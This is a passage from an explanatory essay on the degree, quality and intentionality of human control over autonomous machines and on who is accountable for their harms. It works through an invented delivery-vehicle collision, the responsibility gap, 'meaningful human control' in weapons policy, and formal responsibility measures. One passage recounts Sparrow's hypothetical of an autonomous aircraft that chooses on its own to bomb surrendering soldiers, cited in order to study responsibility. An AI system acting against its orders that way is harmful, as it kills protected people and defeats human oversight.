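# Degree, quality and intentionality of human control over machines, and who is accountable for what machines do

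## What control over a machine is and what accountability asks of it

Human control over machines, a subject in ethics, law and engineering, concerns autonomous machines, which select and carry out actions without a person deciding each one, such as driverless cars, some weapons, and the software that runs a group of lifts. People care about control mostly because of accountability. A person is accountable for an outcome when others can rightly call on them to answer for it and to bear consequences for it. Whoever swings a hammer controls it and answers for what it hits, but several people have some control over an autonomous machine. Developers build it, a deployer decides to use it, and an operator may supervise it while it runs. After an accident, each can blame the others.

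In an invented case, a driverless delivery vehicle hits a cyclist at dusk. Nobody wanted the cyclist hurt. The vehicle's operator, who is watching twelve vehicles, gets an alert 1.5 seconds before the impact but needs about 3 seconds to react. The deployer, a delivery company, has raised each operator's load from four vehicles to twelve to save money, and its managers knew the reaction times when they did so. The developer's tests have shown that the software misses bicycles at dusk.

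Engineers would describe this operator as "on the loop", meaning that she watches the machine and can intervene. A person "in the loop" must approve each action, and a person "off the loop" can neither approve actions nor intervene once the machine is running. The operator's job description put her on the loop, but she was effectively off it for those 1.5 seconds because she could not intervene.

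### Control and its three dimensions

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a controller controls a thing when the controller can put it into whichever of its normal states the controller wants. The definition is limited to normal states because a person can control a van even though it can't fly. It also requires only the ability to change the thing's state, so a person who could stop the van at any moment but lets it roll on is still controlling it.

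Control in this sense is different from causation, and Dennett (2019) points to remote control and ballistic trajectories to show it. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it lands, but once it has left the hand no wish of the thrower's will move it. At dusk on that street the developer is roughly in the thrower's position. The developer's work is among the causes of the collision, and the developer can do nothing more about it. (The comparison flatters the developer a little, who had thrown a good many stones in testing and knew where they tended to land.)

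Most real control comes in degrees, though Dennett's definition reads as all or nothing. A person's degree of control is how reliably, and in how wide a range of circumstances, they can make the machine do what they want. For most of her shift, the operator can stop any one of the twelve vehicles if she has three seconds, but just before the collision she has almost no control over the vehicle involved. The deployer can ground the whole fleet or cut the operator's load back to four vehicles, but can't make a particular vehicle brake immediately. The developer can change how every vehicle reacts to bicycles, starting with the next release. So we can say who had the most control only if we specify over what and when.

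Control does not have to be perfect. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, allows for events such as sudden illness, which can take away anyone's control, as long as they are not routine or expected. Its example of too little control is an unmarked dial that lets a person choose left or right but not how far. The dial gives "bare control", which probably falls short of meaningful control.

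Now suppose a different operator has a brake that works instantly but a screen that shows the street behind the vehicle. She can stop the vehicle whenever she wants, but she can't tell when she should. She has a high degree of control, but its quality is poor. Quality of control covers whether a person exercises control with understanding, time and capacity, and whether the machine responds to the reasons that matter, such as a bicycle in front of it. Degree and quality overlap somewhat. Too little time is a defect of quality, but if the time is short enough, the vehicle also won't stop, which is a matter of degree. Still, control is often enough high in degree but poor in quality, or the reverse, to justify separate terms.

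The third dimension, intentionality of control, is how closely the machine's act carries out something a person meant it to do. The delivery run very closely carried out what the deployer meant, but nobody intended the collision. The collision did result from something the deployer's managers intended, which was to run vehicles at dusk with one person watching twelve of them. How far an intention to take a risk extends to the harm that follows is a hard question, and the involvement of a machine doesn't make it easier.

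No published author appears to divide control into exactly degree, quality and intentionality. The division sorts a literature in which people often write about one of the three and call it control. The nearest match is *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), which ties a person's responsibility for a system's output to how specific their intention about that output was. It links specific intent to the level of control over the system, and grades fault by what the person knew or should have known, using criminal law's descending scale of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. It therefore covers intention, level of control and knowledge, but quality is broader than knowledge because an operator can know everything about the vehicle and still have only 1.5 seconds to act.

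### What people ask for when they ask who is accountable

"Who is accountable for the cyclist's injuries?" can be at least four questions, and people who give different answers are sometimes not disagreeing.

One question is whose acts or omissions contributed causally to what happened. That includes a great many people, even the customer who ordered the parcel, since without her order the vehicle would have been on another street. Nobody would hold her accountable for it, so causation alone does little to determine who is accountable.

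Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for an outcome, and it usually requires fault. Here the operator has a good excuse, because she could not have braked in time. The managers who set the load at twelve have a much weaker excuse. Answerability is milder and means owing others an explanation, whether or not one is at fault. The operator may owe the cyclist an account of what she saw and when, even if she did nothing blameworthy. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without blame. Under strict liability, which requires no fault, a company may have to pay for harm that it took every care to avoid.

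Writers on the subject do not agree on how to distinguish these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes moral responsibility as overlapping with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality. The philosopher Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, uses "accountability" more narrowly than most. For her, it sometimes requires only that people can find out why a decision was made, for example to check whether the reasons were fair. Software might make that possible, and she mentions LIME, a program that explains the outputs of other models. But she argues that software cannot supply responsibility, because nobody can currently hold a machine responsible in any meaningful sense. In the terms used above, a good event log might contribute a lot to answerability for the collision, but it would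 not shift blame or liability.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it. They must know, or be able to consider, what their actions may lead to. They must also be free to act otherwise. The operator lacked control, since nothing she could have done after the alert would have prevented the impact. The deployer and the developer largely meet the knowledge condition, but they are connected to the collision through other people's work, and each can say that it would not have happened without the other.

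This last difficulty is called the problem of many hands. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have been harmless without the rest. In this case many people could be blamed, most of them with some justification, but a worse possibility is that there is no one to blame.

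### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from ordinary machines and their operating manuals. A manual specifies what the machine will do, which lets the operator predict its behavior and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

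He then describes a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. In a sandstorm, it falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible, and nobody else is responsible either. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost. In a second version, the vehicle learns by storing pictures of terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each was to cross, and uses them to pick its route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the route resulted from what the machine learned on Mars. Matthias thinks such cases will become common, because a machine that learns while it works must make errors in the process, and because many machines act too fast, or have much better information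 than their operators, so nobody can supervise them.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft had not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear; perhaps it had calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself should be tried for the crime, and finds none of them appropriate. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes his conclusion as the classic statement of the problem: insisting that the officer is responsible means accepting that officers will sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".

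Put together, the argument runs like this.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. (This is the premise in dispute.)
2. Some autonomous machines cause harms that no developer, deployer or operator could predict or prevent.
3. Nobody has control over what they can neither predict nor prevent.
4. So no person is responsible for those harms.
5. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
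6. For at least some of those harms, someone ought to be responsible.
7. So there are harms for which someone ought to be responsible and nobody is.

A harm of that kind is a responsibility gap. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most objections target premise 1 because "control" could mean either a high enough degree of control or control of good enough quality. Some would make responsibility depend on a person's intention instead. Others hold that a person can be responsible without having control at the moment of harm, if they had it earlier or took on the responsibility in some other way.

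Premise 2 is also somewhat doubtful, because it depends on what exactly nobody could predict. Matthias discusses a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and says the manufacturer could not have foreseen that specific behaviour. He argues that statistical predictions do not help settle responsibility, since knowing that 97% of lifts run near their best does not guarantee that this one will. But in a footnote he allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly describe their dangers. This is a large concession, because it bases responsibility on control over the sale, which the manufacturer plainly had, rather than on control over the mishap.

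In the delivery case, nobody could have predicted that this cyclist would be hit on this evening, but anyone who read the test results could have predicted that some cyclist would eventually be hit. If premise 2 is about the particular event, the collision may count as a gap. If it is about the kind of event, there is no gap, and two parties knew a lot about the risk. The second reading seems closer to how people treat other risky products, though it does not settle cases where a machine fails in a new kind of way.

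Sparrow's version requires machines that act on ends of their own, not just unpredictable ones. He holds that when an agent acts on its own ends, others cannot be responsible for its acts. He also says that present "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and he leaves open whether any machine will be autonomous in the strong sense. A delivery vehicle that fails to detect bicycles is far from autonomous in that sense. Sparrow defends premise 6 for war, where he thinks respect for the enemy requires that someone be responsible for each death. The premise is false for a lost Mars vehicle, as Matthias's own first version shows. The case of a badly hurt cyclist is closer to Sparrow's than to that of the Mars vehicle, but people can reasonably disagree about how close.

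### "Meaningful" human control

The phrase "meaningful human control", which most people now use to discuss these questions, also came from the weapons debate. Officials and campaigners had spoken of "human control" over weapons for years before the longer phrase appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law (not Sparrow's article of the same title). The British government had told parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an aircraft that finds a target and fires based on its own sensors, called this "only a small technical step", and said it could be entirely legal.

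Article 36 saw that both statements could be true at once. Some human always sets the parameters of a mission, so if that counts as human control, every weapon is under human control and the promise rules out no weapon. The organisation therefore asked that operators have adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects, that a person take a positive action to start each attack, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable. It wanted this for every individual attack, because a person who releases a weapon to make many attacks cannot consider each one in time. Two years later, in a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

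That is why readers took "meaningful" to refer to the quality of control. The person at the button is present, and the weapon does not fire without them, but they have no grounds for deciding whether to press it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that "meaningful human control" explicitly emphasises the quality of control and is more precise than describing people as in or on the loop. It also acknowledges that "meaningful" is subjective. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) goes further, saying that the word mainly signals that people have yet to agree on a definition. Moyes was managing partner of Article 36, which coined the phrase, so this is close to its inventors saying that they left it undefined on purpose. The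 lack of a definition probably helped the phrase gain support in the UN weapons talks, where states could welcome it without agreeing on what it required.

Article 36's list of ingredients for meaningful control includes accountability, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain accountability by control. If control only counts as meaningful once someone is accountable, it is circular to say that they are accountable because they had meaningful control. The other two ingredients, information and action, do not have this problem.

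More than that one word is undefined. UNIDIR asked whether the control is supposed to be over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. "Human" is just as unclear. For the delivery vehicle, it could mean the operator, the developer who chose the training data, a government that decides whether such vehicles may drive at dusk, or even the cyclist, who would steer differently if she could tell whether the vehicle had detected her. What they control might be the data that go into the software, the situations the vehicle meets, or only what the vehicle does.

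Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) made the first attempt at a full philosophical theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They proposed two conditions, tracking (the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts) and tracing (its outcomes lead back to a person who can rightly answer for them). Before proposing these conditions, they made three observations about what any such theory has to capture, and the observations fit the delivery case well.

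A person who is in the loop and can influence some parts of a process may still be unable to influence the parts that matter morally, or may have too little information or too few options. The operator could brake, but the alert time, the number of vehicles and the software's inability to detect bicycles at dusk were all fixed before she started work.

Contributing to the outcome through intentional acts is not enough either. People may lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, or may be unable to understand what the system can do. Suppose the operator had deliberately sent the vehicle down that street, wrongly believing that it would detect a bicycle. Her intentional act would have helped cause the collision, but her control would still have been poor.

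Different kinds of legal responsibility need different kinds of control. Tort and strict liability, under which people pay for harm, may need only fairly simple causal control. Criminal responsibility usually needs knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a political wish to keep somebody responsible is not enough, because without the right kind of control, holding a person responsible may be unfair and may be hard for a tribunal to do.

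People want control for different reasons, and Davidovic thinks they should state their reason first. She lists five: safety and precision; responsibility and accountability; morality and dignity; democratic engagement and consent; and the stability of institutions. If the delivery company wants safety, it should put the human wherever that results in the fewest crashes, which might be away from a screen. If it wants the public to trust its vehicles, a watching operator may help even when she makes no difference to the number of crashes, as may be true of the woman with twelve vehicles. If it wants to know who is responsible, Davidovic accepts that even an arbitrary assignment of control might be enough, as long as it is clear.

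Davidovic's view conflicts with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's on that last point. The company could write into the operator's contract that she answers for all twelve vehicles. That would make responsibility completely clear, but on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view it would probably be unfair to her. Davidovic reduces this problem by adding that the responsible person should know enough about the system to form a justified belief about it. The operator would not meet this condition if she had never seen the dusk tests. If she had seen them, she would meet it but would still have had a second and a half less than she needed.

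## The view that accountability follows the degree of control

Suppose the alert had reached the delivery vehicle's operator 3.1 seconds before the impact, barely longer than she needs to react. She might have stopped the vehicle on a good evening but not when she was tired. Almost everyone would excuse her for failing with the 1.5 seconds she actually had, but almost nobody would if she had had ten seconds and a clear view of the street. It seems more natural to think that her excuse weakens gradually as her chance of stopping the vehicle rises than that it disappears at a particular tenth of a second.

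Probably the best argument for making accountability follow the degree of control is that having no control is a complete excuse and control comes in degrees, so the more control someone has, the more they should answer for. Nobody then answers for more than they could affect, as Sparrow's officer would if blamed for what the aircraft did. The view also puts most of the burden on whoever can do most to prevent the next accident. And it offers a way to divide responsibility for an outcome among many people, much as juries do when they assign percentages of fault.

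People tend to conflate a modest version of this view with an ambitious one. On the modest version, a person's accountability can't exceed their control, but it can fall short of it. On the ambitious version, accountability is proportional to control, so a person with 30% of the control bears 30% of the accountability. The argument about the operator's excuse supports the modest version fairly well. It supports the ambitious version only if nothing else, such as what she knew or wanted, affects her accountability. The ambitious version also requires a numerical measure of control, and there are at least three proposals for one.

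### Control as a rate of success

*The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) describes a terrible baseball player, Frankie, who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit a home run, and his intention caused the swing. But he had almost no control over where the ball went, because he couldn't do it again, especially if the pitch were an inch higher or slightly faster.

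Shepherd measures control by repetition. We fix an intention, which he treats as a plan, and decide how closely the result must match the plan to count as a success. We then consider a large set of circumstances, most of them hypothetical, in which the person has that intention and tries to carry it out. The person's degree of control, for that intention and that standard of success, is the rate at which they succeed across the set. His example is Bill, who throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. Bill hits it 11 times, so his control is 0.11 by the strictest standard. He gets within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control is 0.46 or 0.82 by those looser standards. Shepherd doubts that there is any precise further fact about how much control Bill has in total.

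Suppose an operator intends to stop a vehicle before it hits anything, and would succeed in 97 of 100 daytime emergencies but 4 of 100 at dusk. Both figures are correct, though the delivery company would probably quote the first. Shepherd requires the set of circumstances to be "well-selected", meaning that it must give an interesting measure. The set has to be large enough for robust statistics, and the person's own powers have to stay fixed in some principled way. These requirements don't settle which set to use when deciding who should answer for an accident. If the accident happened at dusk, using emergencies at dusk seems fairer than using those from the whole day. But if we keep adding details of the actual evening until only one outcome is possible, every degree of control becomes 0 or 1, and accountability has no intermediate degrees to follow.

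Shepherd offers some help with choosing the set. He distinguishes "narrow" control, where only the person's own state varies, from "wide" control, where the surroundings vary too. He also separates "cold" control from "hot" control, where desires or fears interfere. One of his examples is a basketball player who makes 91% of his free throws but keeps missing when the game depends on them. Accountability can't depend only on hot control, however. An operator who reliably watches her screens except when her phone is within reach has less hot control than a colleague who can ignore his, but few people would accept that as an excuse.

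Shepherd also holds that if two free throws differ only by noise and only one goes in, the player exercised the same degree of control in both. By the same reasoning, two companies that run identical fleets at dusk have the same degree of control, even if, by bad luck, only one of them hits a cyclist. If accountability follows control alone, the two companies are equally accountable. Some people will accept that conclusion, and others will take it as a reason to doubt the premise.

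Machines create a more serious difficulty. If the operator presses "start", intending the vehicle to arrive safely, and 999 trips in 1,000 end safely, her success rate is 0.999. Her intention helped to cause each trip, but the software did nearly all the driving. Dennett's definition covers whichever normal state the controller wants, which suggests measuring her success with several different intentions, such as stopping here or turning there. If she succeeds only when she wants what the vehicle was going to do anyway, she doesn't have much control over it.

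### The human share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, deal with this difficulty directly, by measuring what the person adds to the machine. They borrow the idea of entropy from information theory. The entropy of an outcome, written H, is the average uncertainty about it in bits. An outcome that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In general,

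H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Z. The human share of responsibility for the outcome Z is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Here Y stands for everything on the machine's side: the information it took in, its analysis and the action it selected. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known. In the model, any remaining uncertainty comes from the person, so the ratio is the person's share. It is 0 if Y completely determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of Y.

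Take a reviewer who approves or rejects loan applications after seeing a machine's recommendation. The machine recommends approval half the time. She departs from its advice in 5% of cases, equally often whether the advice is yes or no, so the outcomes are also half approvals and carry 1 bit. Someone who knows the advice is still uncertain by 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95), which is 0.216 + 0.070, or about 0.29 bits. Dividing by 1 bit gives a human share of 0.29. The same calculation with other rates gives this:

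| How often the reviewer departs from the advice | H(Z \| Y) in bits | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The share rises much faster than the rate of departure. A reviewer who overrules the machine in three cases out of ten already gets 88% of the responsibility. (The last two rows are odd, and they matter later.)

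Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target, with a person making the final decision. In their main example, one object in five is a real target. The person and the machine each receive a different clue, and each has a "detection sensitivity", which is how far apart targets and non-targets appear, in standard deviations. The person is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. The human share falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times. The share is close to 100% when the machine's sensitivity is less than a third of the person's. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is about 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the person little reason to rely on it.

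The share also depends on how similarly the designers and the operator weigh errors. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the share is under 10% if they weigh errors in the same way, but rises to 40–50% if they weigh them very differently, since the operator then has less reason to follow advice that serves the designers' priorities.

In this model, the person makes the final decision in every case and can fire or hold fire against the machine's advice. Her share in the outcome can still be close to nothing, because a sensible person defers to a much better machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop doesn't by itself give the human a meaningful part in the outcome. They warn that blaming her anyway may expose her to unjustified legal liability and lead her to blame herself for things she barely affected.

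This is a good argument against including people only for show, but it is weaker as an argument about accountability, because the share measures how much difference a person makes on average, not how much she could have made. Suppose a loan reviewer reads every file, forms her own opinion, and finds that the machine was right each time. Her share is 0, the same as that of a colleague who approves the advice without opening the files. Either of them could have refused any loan, so both have a high degree of control in the sense of being able to bring about what they want, but only the first has used it properly.

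Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model assumes the person and the machine don't change over time, so it handles learning badly, and that it ignores how long decisions take. It therefore can't be applied without modification to the operator on the evening of the collision, because her whole problem was that she had a second and a half too little time. Experimenters have since compared the model's predictions with what people do.

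### Counting the changes that would have mattered

After an accident, people usually want to know about that event, not an average. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives a measure for single events. Causation is normally all or nothing, but they add degrees to it by counting.

Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0. No single voter was decisive, since Mr. B would still have won 10–1 if any one of them had switched. But if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and each of Mr. B's remaining voters would have been decisive. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person's act. In the 11–0 vote k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote k is 0, so each winning voter's degree is 1. In a 1001–0 vote each voter's degree is 1/501. Anyone whose act was not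 a cause has a degree of 0.

These numbers are not shares of a whole. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election each have a degree of 1, for a total of 6. So the measure can't divide a bill for damages without further rules.

Suppose that the vehicle in the collision would have stopped if its software had detected the bicycle, or if the operator had reacted to an alert that came early enough. The collision depends directly on the developer's software, so the developer's degree is 1. If the operator reacted as fast as she could but too late, her reaction was not a cause and her degree is 0. If she was looking out of the window and never reacted, one change (an earlier alert) would have made her inattention decisive, so her degree is 1/2. An intermediate degree seems sensible for someone who failed to do something that wouldn't have helped.

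The operator's degree of responsibility depends on how we describe the case. If the alert was late because of both a short-range sensor and a badly chosen threshold, two changes are needed, and the inattentive operator's degree drops to 1/3. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may not be one right model of a situation. He considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better, as they already do in court. It is less of an advantage for the operator, whose degree of responsibility depends on how many factors an engineer included in the model.

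Douer and Meyer have other objections to using the measure for human–machine systems. It is deterministic and applies to a known set of past actions, whereas a designer needs to know what the person will contribute on average in future. It also fits best when people act as substitutes for one another, as voters do, but an operator and a machine mostly do different jobs that depend on each other.

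The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. In one of their examples, a firing squad has ten excellent marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible but not to blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They add that what he should have known may matter more for legal purposes.

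### Why scales of automation don't measure control

Engineers ranked machines by their independence long before these measures existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting without involving the person. At one level near the middle, the computer acts if a person approves. At the next, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. These two levels correspond roughly to having a person in the loop and on the loop.

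The Society of Automotive Engineers has a similar scale for cars. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), a driver at level 2 must keep her hands on the wheel, and at level 3 she can let go but must take over when prompted. At level 4 the car can handle the situation even if she doesn't respond, and level 5 is full automation.

Such scales measure how much of the work a person does, which can differ from how much the person can change the result. A lift passenger does almost none of the work, and a computer may decide which lift comes and how fast it moves, but she nearly always gets to the floor she wants. A person steering a van on ice does all the work but has little control over where it goes.

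Firlej and Taeihagh give an example from weapons. People set the terms on which Weapon A selects and engages targets, but after that nobody can override it, so the human is out of the loop. Weapon B is the same except that a person can veto an engagement in a very short time. On paper she is on the loop, and B belongs a step further down the scale of autonomy than A. If the time is too short for her to use, her success rate at stopping a bad attack is about the same with both weapons. The opposite can also happen, where two levels differ in name and the person's contribution does not. In Douer and Meyer's model, a person who must authorise each attack and one who must abort it get the same score, because each has the same information and makes the same choice. The only difference is whether doing nothing means yes or no. (With a tired or distracted person, that difference could be large,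 but their model assumes she is neither.)

A single level also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. A sentry gun described by Firlej and Taeihagh finds its own targets but does not navigate, move or fire on its own, while some guided munitions move and trigger themselves but do not choose the target. It is hard to say which is more autonomous. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, reject a single ordered scale partly for this reason and partly because it leaves out context. Authority can also move between people and machines. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, discuss machines that initiate such transfers, so a driver may have a different level of control at the end of a skid than at the start.

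### How close to the attack a person must decide

If the degree of control depends on when we measure it, we need to know which moment counts, and for weapons this is still disputed. The philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell want a human decision close in time to each attack, and Article 36's demand for control over every attack has much the same effect. A person who decided on an attack an hour ago has less control over it, because they can't respond if a school bus arrives before the explosion.

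Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, holds that people can exercise enough control earlier, through the procedures for planning attacks and selecting targets. The paper argues that the machine doesn't have to be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians or judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, though lawyers often ask whether a machine could ever do either. On this view, the people who decide whether, where and how to use the weapon make those judgements.

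Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch version of this idea, the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, in which forces pursue unplanned targets. They also find it deeply problematic to let a weapon act without human restraint after release, especially among civilians. However, they consider one strict rule for every weapon and every use too restrictive.

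Their middle position fits the idea of degrees of control better than either side's position does. The degree of control depends on how much can change after the last human decision, and the time that passes is only a rough guide to that. A planner who releases a weapon for ten minutes against warships in an empty sea may have more control over whom it kills than a person who approves a strike on a crowded street five seconds beforehand. Roorda is right that early decisions can carry a high degree of control, but they do so only where people can predict both the surroundings and the weapon, which is hard with weapons that learn. Firlej and Taeihagh cite American defence documents from before 2018 that found existing tests inadequate for software that learns and adapts.

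Firlej and Taeihagh find two kinds of control in the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. "Control-by-design" relies on testing and legal review, while a "finger on the button" lets an operator stop an engagement. However, the directive allowed officials to waive the finger on the button and most of the testing for an "urgent military operational need", which it didn't define. Only the legal review remained a firm requirement.

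International texts mostly do not specify how much control humans should have or when they should exercise it. Bode (2025) notes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that the principles of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons highlight the need for a certain quality of "human-machine interaction". An American political declaration similarly calls for senior officials to oversee military AI "effectively and appropriately". A state could accept either phrase whether it agreed with Asaro or with Roorda.

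### Coin tosses and unanimous votes

The table has some odd results. A reviewer who ignores the loan machine and tosses a coin departs from its advice half the time. Her share is 1, so she looks fully responsible. A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the machine advises has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the advice can predict her decision perfectly. She looks no more responsible than a reviewer who approves whatever the machine advises.

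Douer and Meyer have a partial reply. Their general formula doesn't assume rationality, but when they apply the model to weapons, they assume a rational person who tries to get the best results, so a decision that is independent of the machine reflects the person's own information. This rules out deciding by coin toss, but not a person who can barely tell a target from a non-target and works with a machine that is much worse. They acknowledge that her share would still be high.

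A score of 1 also isn't obviously wrong for the coin-tosser. She did decide those loans, the machine had no influence on them, and if she ruined someone by tossing a coin, we would want her to answer for all of it. The score is plausible as a measure of causal contribution but fails as a measure of control, because she can't bring about the result she ought to want. Her success rate at approving the right loans, which is the sort of thing Shepherd measures, is no better than chance. Two reasonable measures of "degree" therefore give her a perfect score and a very poor one, so anyone who proposes to make accountability proportional to control has to say which measure they mean.

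Shepherd's measure has its own problem because it presupposes a plan. If we can only measure control relative to what a person intends, then degree depends on intention, and a company that never formed any plan about cyclists would have no degree of control over hitting them. Shepherd mostly answers this by letting us specify a goal independently of anyone's actual intention and ask how often the person would achieve it if they tried. We can then ask how often the company would avoid hitting cyclists if it tried. The goal no longer has to be one the company had, but somebody still has to choose it, and they will presumably choose it because the company owed it to cyclists. The measurement therefore depends on a judgement about duty.

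The view is hardest to defend when a person has a small share of control but is badly at fault. Suppose the delivery company has a board of eleven, all of whom have seen the dusk tests, and they vote 11–0 to keep the vehicles on the road. Each member has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, whereas in a 6–5 vote each member of the majority would have a degree of 1. It would be absurd for a director to become less blameworthy because her colleagues were equally reckless. On a large enough board, a unanimous vote would also reduce each member's degree to almost zero.

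The degree of blame doesn't solve this. If the managers thought there was a one-in-ten chance that their decision would lead to a cyclist's injury, their degree of blame is about 1/10. But taking a 10% risk of maiming someone to save on wages is more than a tenth of a wrong. Expected responsibility measures how big the risk was, not whether the managers had a good reason to take it.

Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and that both seem necessary for moral questions. They give the example of President Truman, who was certainly partly responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether his decision was morally reprehensible also depends on what else he could have done and what would have happened then.

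A defender of the degree view can give a better reply by changing what the directors are accountable for. Each director had only a little control over the result of the vote but complete control over her own vote, so she can answer fully for voting recklessly and only partly for the collision. This works quite well, and it keeps the ceiling intact because nobody answers for more than they controlled. But it gives up proportionality, since the seriousness of a reckless vote now depends on what the director knew and why she voted that way, and neither is an amount of control. The eleven directors together also may not fully answer for the cyclist's injuries, even though each answers fully for her own vote.

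### Matching responsibility to ability and authority

Engineers who design shared control between people and machines have a principle that is close to the ceiling. It comes from Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt it as one of four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. Ability is what a person can actually do, given their skill, information, tools and time. Authority is what the system and the organisation permit them to do. A person's authority should not exceed their ability, and their responsibility should not exceed their authority:

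responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

The operator fails the second part of this, because the late alert left her unable to brake even though she had the authority to. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use nearly the same example, a car that warns its driver only at the last second. They also describe a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on a machine's recommendations. They argue that giving people final authority isn't enough if those people have lost track of the situation or lost the skill through lack of practice. The first part can also fail. Douer and Meyer mention the "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation gives someone a duty without the power to carry it out. An operator would be in this bind if she could see that dusk was dangerous but her contract forbade her to halt the fleet.

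The principle avoids most of the problems with the measures because it doesn't need an exact number. We only need to recognize when someone is held responsible for more than they could do, which is often possible without a formula. A designer can then either raise the person's ability or lower their responsibility. The delivery company could lengthen the alert time and reduce the operator's load, or it could stop treating the operator as in charge of twelve vehicles.

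The second option invites abuse. If less control always meant less accountability and nothing more, a company could escape blame by giving nobody much control. It could buy vehicles that nobody can stop, assign nobody to monitor them, and say after each collision that nobody could have prevented it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue against this that only humans can bear responsibility and that it must trace back to someone, including managers and designers, with more of it going to those who exert more control.

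The degree view can account for this if it counts control over how much control other people have. The managers could not have braked the vehicle that evening, but they set the operator's load and could have changed it on any working day. Their degree of control over that decision was far higher than hers ever was.

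## The view that accountability follows the quality of control

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each time she presses it, a weapon fires. The case is meant to show what the word "meaningful" excludes. By most measures of degree, she has a lot of control, because the weapon never fires without her and she could always hold fire. But she would press the button the same way whether the weapon was pointed at a tank or a school bus.

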